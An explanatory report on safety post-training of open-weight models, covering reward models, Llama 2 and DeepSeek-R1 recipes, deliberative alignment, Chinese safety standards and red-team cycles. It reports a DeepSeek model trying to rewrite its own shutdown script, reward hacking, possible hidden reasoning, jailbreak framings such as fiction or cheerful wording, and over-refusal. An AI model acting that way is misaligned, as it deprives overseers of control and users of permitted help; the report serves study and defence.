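# How labs that release frontier open-weight models train them for safety, and how feedback shapes the training

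## What happens to a model between pretraining and the release of its weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest language models of 2026 have trillions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer, keep it after the developer withdraws it, and train it further for any purpose.

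Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. All training after that is called post-training, and every lab does some before releasing a model as a finished assistant. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools, and it includes most of a lab's safety training. It is also the last time a lab that publishes weights can change every copy of the model, because the lab cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

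### Open weights, open source and hosted services

People often call these models open source, which is usually wrong. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, keeps that term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can repeat or study the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Lambert does count some models as fully open, including Olmo 3 from the research institute Ai2, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between these and weights-only releases because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all. The difference matters for safety because an outsider with only the weights can observe that a model refuses a request but cannot look up the examples that taught it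 to.

Weights also come with a licence. DeepSeek uses MIT, and OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0, both of which are permissive. Other labs attach conditions. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3, and Meta and MiniMax add acceptable-use policies. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms, so it is hard to know how much control they give a lab over copies it cannot see.

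A lab can also offer a model as a hosted service, running it on its own machines and letting users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Anthropic's Claude is available only in this form. Many open-weight models are available both as a hosted service and as a download. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on October 23, 2026, before anyone could download it, and Willison tried it that day (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The weights reached Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On a hosted service, the lab can add guardrails that a download does not include. These are filters or monitors outside the model, such as a classifier that checks prompts and answers.

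### Two requests, stage by stage

A fraudster might ask for an email that poses as a bank and gets the reader to type in a password, while a plumber might ask for a polite email to a customer who has not paid a bill. Both requests call for a persuasive message about money, and post-training has to teach the model to distinguish them.

**Pretraining.** The raw model has no tendency to refuse requests. Given either request, it continues the text in some likely way, which might be the email or more requests of the same kind. Developers filter the training text beforehand. DeepSeek's undated explainer, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, lists hate speech, pornography, violence and spam among the material the company removes. But text drawn from much of the web will still include plenty of fraudulent emails, if only in articles warning about them.

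**Supervised fine-tuning.** The lab now trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it wants. The plumber's request is paired with a good reminder, and the fraudster's with a short refusal. DeepSeek's researchers produce most of the company's question-and-answer pairs, though a small portion may draw on user input. The company also adds specialised safety data during post-training. The model learns by imitating the examples, which works well for similar prompts but doesn't directly teach it which of two passable answers is better.

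**Preference data.** To teach that lesson, the lab has the model write two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model records which is best. For the fraudster, a refusal ranks above a convincing fake. For the plumber, a polite note that states the amount ranks above a curt one, and both rank above an answer that refuses because the message would put financial pressure on its recipient. Labs can easily leave out comparisons that rank a helpful answer above a refusal, and without them nothing in the preference data trains the model to stop refusing requests like the plumber's.

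The lab uses those records to train a second model, called a **reward model**, that scores any answer. The score has to reflect both concerns, so a useful reminder can score high in one case and a firm refusal in the other.

In **reinforcement learning**, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The weakness is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If the reward model gives higher scores to cautious-sounding text, the main model may add two paragraphs on debt-collection law to the plumber's reminder.

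Labs vary this standard order. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each one goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answer, as with code that has tests, simple rules can supply the score. For tasks that are harder to check, the model grades answers against a written rubric, which replaces the conventional reward model and its need for large numbers of human judgements. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small set of human annotations.

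More than ten specialists then serve as teachers for a single final model. The final model writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities for each token toward the teachers' by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The refusal to help the fraudster has to carry over to the merged model. If only some of the specialists learned to refuse well, the outcome presumably depends on their weights and on which prompts DeepSeek uses at this stage. DeepSeek doesn't list a safety specialist among its examples, and the report's table of contents has no section on safety, so it is unclear how the merger handles refusals.

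There is clearer evidence of how much post-training can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with far more computation spent on post-training. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

**Evaluation.** Before release, the lab runs the model on large sets of prompts and has a red team deliberately try to make it misbehave, so that the lab can find and fix its failures. The red team might ask for a fake bank email as a scene in a novel, or in pieces over ten messages. Evaluators also need borderline prompts, which are acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a company's security officer asking for a fake bank email for staff training. A lab that plans to publish weights can also try malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining its own model as an attacker might to estimate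 the worst case.

**Release.** Putting a model on a hosted service and publishing its weights are separate decisions. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 3, 2026 requires a separate approval for each, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Much of the argument over publishing weights concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

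### Helpfulness, harmlessness and capability

Labs aim post-training at three targets, and each needs its own measure.

Helpfulness is how well the model serves people with acceptable requests. Labs measure it by how often judges prefer the model's answers to another model's, and by the false refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests that the model declines. Harmlessness is how reliably the model avoids giving help that the lab's policy forbids. Labs usually measure it by the violation rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers in breach of that policy. Capability is what the model can do, whoever is asking. Labs measure it with benchmark scores, such as the share of programming tasks solved.

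Each of these numbers means little without the others. A model that declines everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. A weak model can also look harmless because the fake bank emails it writes would fool nobody, but that harmlessness disappears as the model improves. Labs sometimes give up capability on purpose. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the model's weights. A model that lacks a skill doesn't need to refuse requests to use it, which appeals to a lab that expects strangers to retrain its model. The drawback is that people who defend computer systems may want the same skill.

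### Where the feedback comes from

A lab learns how its model behaves from four groups of people. Paid annotators write example answers and choose between candidates. Users of the lab's own products rate answers, complain, and rephrase questions the model handled badly. The red team reports the failures it provokes. Outsiders test the model once it is public. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script.

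When other people run a model on their own machines, the lab that released it can't see how they use it. A firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends DeepSeek no prompts, ratings or complaints. If an invoicing app built on those weights refuses half its customers' requests for payment reminders, DeepSeek finds out only if someone reports it, and a fraudster who has trained the refusals away won't report that. Labs that also run a popular hosted service, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, still get feedback from the people who use it, but those people may not be representative of other users. Amazon (2026), introducing its open-weight model Ergo, stressed that customers can run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data, and such customers use models for tasks that seldom come up in a public chatbot.

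Annotators and the red team can continue as before because they work on the lab's own copy, but they never see the altered versions that others make from it. Outside testers benefit from the release because they can examine the model without an account and study its internal workings as well as its answers. The lab still learns of their findings only if they publish them or get in touch.

Noticing a problem is also less useful when the lab cannot fix it in every copy of the model. DeepSeek (2026) announced in *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that from September 14 it would send all API requests for its V4-Pro model to the newer V4.1-Flash, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro still has it. According to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek's December policy acknowledges that the company has less control over how people use a model once its weights are out.

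### Who publishes weights, and how far they trail

Chinese companies make up much of the field as of December 2026. DeepSeek followed V4 with V4.1-Flash in September and an update in October, which TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) covered. Moonshot has Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai (Zhipu) has GLM-5.3, and Alibaba has the Qwen family, including Qwen3.5 from February. MiniMax, which published the weights of M3, unveiled the 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 on December 3, according to Zheng's *AI周报|DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策；预测市场平台显示黄仁勋离职概率走高* (2026). Even Baidu, long committed to closed models, has published the weights of some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

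American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Ai2's Olmo 3 and Amazon's Ergo, which was released on December 1. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed but published gpt-oss in August 2025. The French lab Mistral makes Mistral Large 4.

The best of these are roughly three months behind the best closed models that the public can use. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and found when a closed model had first reached it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, partly because Moonshot had chosen to offer the model on its API for 12 days first. Earlier estimates were a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and DeepSeek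 placed V4 three to six months behind on reasoning.

These figures may overstate how well the open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Amazon's scores for Ergo and its rivals show the same pattern. DeepSWE is a public programming test, and AI SWE consists of software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training. Both columns give the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

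| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | AI SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 75.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Kimi beats all three closed models on the public test but trails them by 20 points or more on the private one. Ergo's lead over Kimi on the private test deserves some suspicion because the tasks are Amazon's own, but that would not explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also do so well on them. A more likely explanation is that developers tune their models, knowingly or not, toward tests they can see.

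The gap between open models and closed labs' unreleased models is harder to estimate because, as Raschka points out, the unreleased models may have reached the same scores earlier. Feedback could widen this gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A lab whose models run mostly on other people's machines gets less of this feedback.

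## How does a lab train a model to be helpful and harmless at once?

### Who decides what is harmful

Before annotators can label an answer as harmful, or a reward model can learn to score one, someone, usually the lab, has to write down what harmful means. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the eleven standards that DeepSeek used to review conversations on its hosted service. One forbids advice on illegal activities, including online fraud, so it rules out the fake bank email. Under other, less obvious standards, an answer should not forecast an earthquake or a stock market crash in the next six months, explain how to get around network restrictions, or promise a phone call that the assistant cannot make. Answers should also comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", so what counts as harmful depends partly on where the service operates. The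 "predefined safety guidelines" that DeepSeek used for its training data may or may not be the same list.

Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must also meet an official definition of safety. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the image of the state, and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. Two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

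TC260 tests whether a model refuses too little or too much. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then samples at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. In a separate test of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

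The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as topics such as gender and health, so a provider can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. But the required topics don't cover requests like the security officer's for a fake bank email to use in staff training, so a model could refuse that request every time and still pass. TC260 also tells providers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. That warning is in a general provision with no pass mark of its own, although the 31 risks include a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit.

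The 90% pass mark in TC260-003 applies to the model's raw output, before any filter or other processing, so a company can't meet it with guardrails alone. TC260-003 covers public services, not downloads, but if a company publishes the same weights it runs on its service, the model people download has also had the training needed to pass.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) turned TC260-003, a committee's technical document, into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass rate, and it suggests two ways to train a model for safety. Providers can fine-tune the model on answers that annotators have labelled for safety. They can also keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use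 it to improve the model, and test the model again. A provider that trains and tests on similar questions will probably get a pass rate that overstates how safe its model is.

*TC260 National AI Standards*, by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But the standard supports the filing process for public AI services, which gives providers a practical reason to follow it.

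### Llama 2: two scores and a switch

Once the lab has a policy, it has to turn that policy into numbers that reinforcement learning can use. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on an early open-weight model, has one of the most complete public accounts of how to do this. Meta's recipe is old now, but knowing it makes later ones easier to follow.

Meta started with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples. It stopped there because the model's own answers were often about as good as the ones annotators wrote, and it moved the annotators to collecting preference data. They wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and recorded how much better it was. They did this for helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. For safety, Meta asked them to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out a bad answer. Meta collected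 more than 1.4 million comparisons.

In the safety task, annotators also recorded which answers were safe. In 18% of the comparisons only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, on the grounds that people will generally think the safer answer is better. That is reasonable when the unsafe answer gives instructions for making a bomb, but it also means that no safety comparison could teach the reward model to rank an unsafe answer above a safe but useless refusal.

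Meta then trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A single model would have had to learn that detailed instructions are good in a recipe for bread and bad in a recipe for explosives, and Meta expected this tension to confuse it. Both learned by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $r(x,y_c)$ is the score for the answer the annotator chose, $r(x,y_r)$ is the score for the rejected one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator rated the chosen answer "significantly better", so the reward model has to score those pairs further apart. A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 with no margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so with the margin, training keeps pushing the scores apart.

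The results support having two models, though specializing helped more with judging helpfulness than with judging safety. When annotators saw a large difference in helpfulness between two responses, the helpfulness model picked the one they preferred 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw a large difference in safety, the safety model matched their choice 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. The training mixtures probably explain some of this, since helpfulness data made up only about 10% of the safety model's mixture, while the helpfulness model was trained on a good deal of safety data.

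Reinforcement learning needs one reward for each answer, and Meta didn't average the two scores. It switched between them:

$$R_c(g\mid p)=\begin{cases}R_s(g\mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(g\mid p)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(g\mid p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this rule, $p$ is the prompt, $g$ is the model's answer, $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. The rule uses only the safety score if the prompt is tagged or if the answer seems unsafe, meaning its safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise it uses the helpfulness score.

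Suppose a user asks a model to write an email from a bank that gets customers to confirm their passwords, and Meta has not tagged the prompt. The first of three possible answers is a convincing fake email. The second explains that banks never ask for passwords and drafts a notice that sends customers to the bank's official app. The third is a one-line refusal. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Reward without a tag | Reward with a tag |
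|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing fake | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Safe alternative | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| One-line refusal | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The fake scores 0.90 on helpfulness and the safe alternative scores 0.60, so the fake would rank higher on helpfulness alone. The rule reverses that order. Because the fake's safety score is below 0.15, its reward is 0.05, while the safe alternative's reward is its helpfulness score of 0.60.

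The last column shows what happens if Meta does tag the prompt. The one-line refusal then scores higher than the safe alternative, because helpfulness no longer counts. If someone tagged the plumber's payment reminder by mistake, a refusal could earn the highest reward there too, so a lab that uses this rule has to choose carefully which prompts to tag.

The rule also needs the tags, because the threshold misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. If the same is true of untagged prompts, the rule would reward nearly half of the unsafe answers to them for helpfulness alone. The cut-off is also abrupt. An answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

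Without a tag, the rule can also compare one answer's safety score with another answer's helpfulness score, even though the two scales may not match. If the one-line refusal had a helpfulness score of 0.03, it would lose to the fake.

Meta rescaled the combined score and subtracted a penalty before using it:

$$R(g\mid p)=\tilde{R}_c(g\mid p)-\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g\mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g\mid p)\big)$$

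$\tilde{R}_c$ is the rescaled score, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of this stage. The penalty grows as $\pi_\theta$ diverges from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Meta found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, since the original model usually would not have written the odd text that happens to score well.

Meta's second precaution against reward hacking was to keep retraining its reward models. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and the main model's answers change during training. Annotators therefore compared answers from the latest version every week, and Meta retrained the reward models before each new round, for five rounds in total. As a check, Meta also scored the answers with a more general reward model trained on public datasets, and it saw no sign that the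 two sets of scores were diverging.

### DeepSeek-R1: two kinds of prompt and a late start

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before its answer. The company trained it mainly on problems with checkable answers. It trained R1 to be helpful and harmless on everything else near the end, in the second of two rounds of reinforcement learning. Like Meta, DeepSeek used two reward models, but it built them differently from Meta's and from each other.

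The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by humans. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, because a model acting as judge may favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four results and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to equate length with quality. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.

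To train the safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The model learned to judge each answer by itself instead of comparing two. This suits a rule that an answer either breaks or doesn't, but the labels don't show whether one safe answer is more useful than another. A curt refusal and a safe alternative to the fake bank email presumably both count as safe. When DeepSeek tested R1, though, its evaluators placed refusals between safe and unsafe answers and preferred an answer that explained the risk.

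The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model also scores the reasoning, because harmful content can appear there even when the final answer is a refusal. Anyone who runs the weights can read that reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for the second round as a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

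- $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ applies to mathematics, code and logic problems. It adds a reward for a correct result to a reward for using the required format.
- $R_{\text{general}}$ applies to other requests. It adds a reward model's score to the format reward.
- $R_{\text{language}}$ is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language, since earlier versions tended to mix Chinese and English.

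DeepSeek in effect tagged every general prompt by placing it in either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset. Only that dataset's reward model scores the answers, so the formula doesn't weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in each answer. The fake bank email would get a safety score if the prompt was in the safety set and a helpfulness score if it was in the helpfulness set. DeepSeek's rule also lacks Meta's 0.15 threshold, which can catch a dangerous answer to a prompt that nobody expected to be dangerous. The model has to learn the balance from the mixture of prompts, about 66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness.

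To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek has the model write 16 answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training makes it more or less likely, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

For example, a group of four answers instead of 16 might receive safety rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

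If the rewards are instead 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the answers are almost equally good. But the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so they push the model about as strongly as before. The reward model's small biases can therefore steer the training when the answers to a prompt differ little in quality.

DeepSeek ran into reward hacking when it trained its model against a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, got worse. The model was finding answers that the reward model scored highly, but losing some of its ability to reason. A program that checks a mathematical result is much harder to exploit in this way, so DeepSeek used no reward models for reasoning tasks.

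To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used general prompts and their preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. Meta had dealt with the same problem by retraining its reward models on fresh comparisons, but DeepSeek considered that too expensive and complicated at its scale. DeepSeek's evidence of hacking concerns the helpfulness model, but the safety prompts were part of the same general data, so they were also limited to the last 400 steps. R1 therefore got safety training in less than a quarter of the round, at least partly because of a flaw in how DeepSeek measured helpfulness.

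### gpt-oss: learning the policy itself

Neither of these recipes gives the model the policy itself. Annotators apply the policy, a reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and the main model learns the rules from the reward model's scores. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a more direct method called deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024 for its closed reasoning models.

First, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a user's request and the relevant part of the company's written safety policy. The model reasons about what the policy implies and then answers. A second model, which also has the policy, judges the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them.

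In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a judge model with access to the safety policy scores new answers, so OpenAI doesn't need people to label each one. The judge is given the answer but not the reasoning, because OpenAI worries that rewarding reasoning for looking good might teach the model to hide its real intentions.

This ought to help most with borderline prompts. The fraudster and the security officer both want a fake bank email, and a model that has only learned to associate such emails with refusals may refuse both. A model that can recall the policy can work out which rule applies, recognize that the officer wants material for staff training, and perhaps write an obvious practice example with a warning in it. It could also reach the wrong conclusion if the fraudster claims to be a security officer. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted more attacks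 and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o. That is encouraging, but o1 was also much better at reasoning in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this training method.

DeepSeek's safety model can penalize harmful text anywhere in a response, including the reasoning, but a model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that only looks harmless. OpenAI does not reward or penalize the content of gpt-oss's reasoning, which keeps it more useful for monitoring the model. But that reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI warns developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

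A downloaded copy of gpt-oss will still recall the policy it was trained on, even if OpenAI later changes that policy.

### The recipes of 2026

DeepSeek trained specialists for V4 and merged them, as the previous section described. *DeepSeek-V4* follows the pipeline of the company's V3.2 model, except that distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed round of reinforcement learning. R1 had learned from its safety reward model in that kind of round, which combined reasoning and general prompts. The account of V4's training pipeline describes no counterpart to that reward model. It covers how hard the model should think, how it should call tools and how long it should keep its reasoning, but not which requests it should refuse.

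DeepSeek may still have trained V4 for safety. The company says elsewhere that it adds safety data during post-training, and its public service in China must meet a safety standard. V4's rubric-based grading would suit safety training, since a rubric could contain a safety policy like the one OpenAI's judge model has, but the account of the pipeline doesn't mention such a rubric.

It would be useful to know, because merging can weaken a refusal. If every specialist had a say on every prompt, and the weights $w_i$ in DeepSeek's merging formula added up to 1, the best possible solution would be

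$$\pi(y)\propto\prod_{i}\pi_{E_i}(y)^{w_i}$$

where $\pi_{E_i}(y)$ is the probability that specialist $i$ gives to response $y$. When the only choice is between refusing and complying, this amounts to averaging the specialists' log-odds. Imagine a specialist that refuses the fraudster with a probability of 99% and another that refuses with a probability of 10%. With equal weights, the merged model would refuse about 77% of the time. With one careful specialist and nine careless ones, it would refuse about 18% of the time.

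DeepSeek's actual procedure probably preserves refusals better than this. DeepSeek says that the final model learns from whichever specialist is relevant to the task, and it sorts training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has a particular teacher. In that case, whether the final model learns to refuse harmful prompts depends on which specialist DeepSeek assigns to them and whether that specialist learned to refuse them. A request for malware, for example, could go to a coding specialist rewarded for passing tests.

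*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, describes reinforcement learning as a central part of post-training. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, an outside reader's notes on the report, Moonshot also released six software repositories under permissive licences, including the sandbox platform it used to train the model as an agent. Other labs can build on that software, but it doesn't show which requests Moonshot taught Kimi to refuse.

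Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of its Nemotron 3 models, in a more traditional order. It used supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of checkable tasks at once, then reinforcement learning from preferences. In the last stage, a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, judged the answers. Leaving preferences until last resembles R1's schedule. Nvidia also publishes a large dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels, which other developers can use to train models and filters.

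Olmo 3 is the easiest to examine because Ai2 has published its post-training data. After supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The safety examples come largely from datasets that Ai2 and its academic partners had already released. One of them, WildJailbreak, has four kinds of prompt:

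- plainly harmful requests
- harmful requests in disguise, such as a fake bank email for a scene in a novel
- harmless requests that sound harmful
- harmless requests with the same elaborate framing as the disguised ones

The last two kinds come with helpful answers, which address the gap in Meta's safety comparisons by showing the model cases where refusing would be a mistake. The fourth kind is especially useful because without it, a model could learn to treat any request involving a novel as an attack.

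### How much the labs disclose

These labs differ more in what they publish than in the basic stages they use.

| Model | What the lab has published about its post-training |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Number of comparisons, loss and reward formulas, the safety threshold and how often it errs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Number of safety examples, reward formulas, training schedule, review policy for the hosted service |
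| gpt-oss | The general method, most fully in OpenAI's work on earlier models |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Stages and the merging formula, with no account of safety training in the pipeline |
| Kimi K3 | A 47-page technical report and some of the training software |
| Nemotron 3 | Stages and much of the data |
| Olmo 3 | Stages, code and the training data, including the safety examples |

DeepSeek has become less open about safety training as its models have become more capable. Readers can work out how many safety examples DeepSeek used for R1 and when it introduced them in training, but they can only infer that it used any for V4.

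A published training formula is less informative without the data it was applied to. Meta published Llama 2's reward rule, including the threshold, but the rule's effect depends on which prompts Meta tagged, and nobody outside Meta can look that up. Olmo 3's training data is public, so a researcher can search it for requests for phishing emails, count how many of the answers are refusals, and read the ones that aren't. With enough computing power, the researcher could also remove the phishing examples, repeat the training and measure what changed. An attacker could use the same data to train a version that never learned to refuse, though fine-tuning the finished model would take far less computing power.

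## How do the findings of internal red teams become training data?

All of these recipes need safety examples. A lab can take some from public datasets and pay annotators to write others, but many of the most useful are requests that its own model has just answered badly. The red team looks for those requests. The lab turns them into training data, retrains the model and has the red team attack the new version.

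### One round, from attack to retraining

Reflection, an American lab, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has one of the fullest recent accounts of this cycle.

Red-teaming starts with a list of risks. Reflection tests Beam for 15 kinds of harm, including fraud, privacy violations, self-harm and biological weapons. Red-teamers are unlikely to search hard for a harm that isn't on the list, so an omission can last through every later round. For *Llama 2*, Meta gave its red-teamers definitions of the risk categories and only a few examples, then assigned each person to a group working on one category or one type of attack.

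The red team attacks a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. Suppose the checkpoint refuses to write a fake email from a bank but agrees when a red-teamer asks for the same email as part of a short story. The red-teamer saves the conversation and labels it. Meta's red-teamers recorded the area of risk and rated how serious it was on a five-point scale, so the company could see where the failures clustered.

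The saved conversation ends in a bad answer, so the lab needs a good one to train the model on. A person can write it, but Reflection generates it with models, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Reflection's judge model discards needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and another model rewrites the reasoning behind the remaining answers so that it weighs principles instead of reciting the safety policy. If the conversation had several turns, Reflection trains only on the last answer, so the earlier turns can include harmful text. The model then learns to stop even when it has already written half of a fraudster's email.

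In each of several rounds, Reflection trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model answer harmfully or refuse needlessly, and added those prompts to the data for the next round.

Reflection then used reinforcement learning, dropping the tasks that the model already handled reliably so that training concentrated on the ones it still got wrong. A judge model decided whether each answer passed. For disguised requests, Reflection also showed the judge the plain request underneath, since a judge that saw only the short story might miss the fraud.

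All this safety data made up only 1.6% of the supervised fine-tuning data for the specialist model that taught Beam its safety behaviour, and safety tasks had only a 5% weight in that specialist's reinforcement learning.

### The human red teams behind Llama 2 and Phi-3

Meta's red team for Llama 2 in 2023 had more than 350 people, drawn from employees, contract workers and outside vendors. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights and creative writing.

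The red teamers found some patterns as well as individual bad answers. Early versions of the model gave unsafe answers without noting any problem. Slightly later ones would say that a request was inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway. Asking for a song, story or poem, or phrasing a harmful request in cheerful, positive language, often got the model to produce content that it refused when asked directly. A pattern is more useful for training than one failed prompt, because trainers can write many examples of it.

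Meta measured progress by the number of successful attacks per person per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time to find a failure rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. An advantage of this measure is that people keep inventing new attacks. But it also depends on who the red-teamers are and how fresh their ideas are, so some of the fall could have come from them running out of things to try.

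Microsoft called this cycle "break-fix" when it trained Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models released in 2024. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024), the model team trained several candidates, ran safety benchmarks on them and passed the best to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently. The model team then used the red team's findings to build new datasets and started again.

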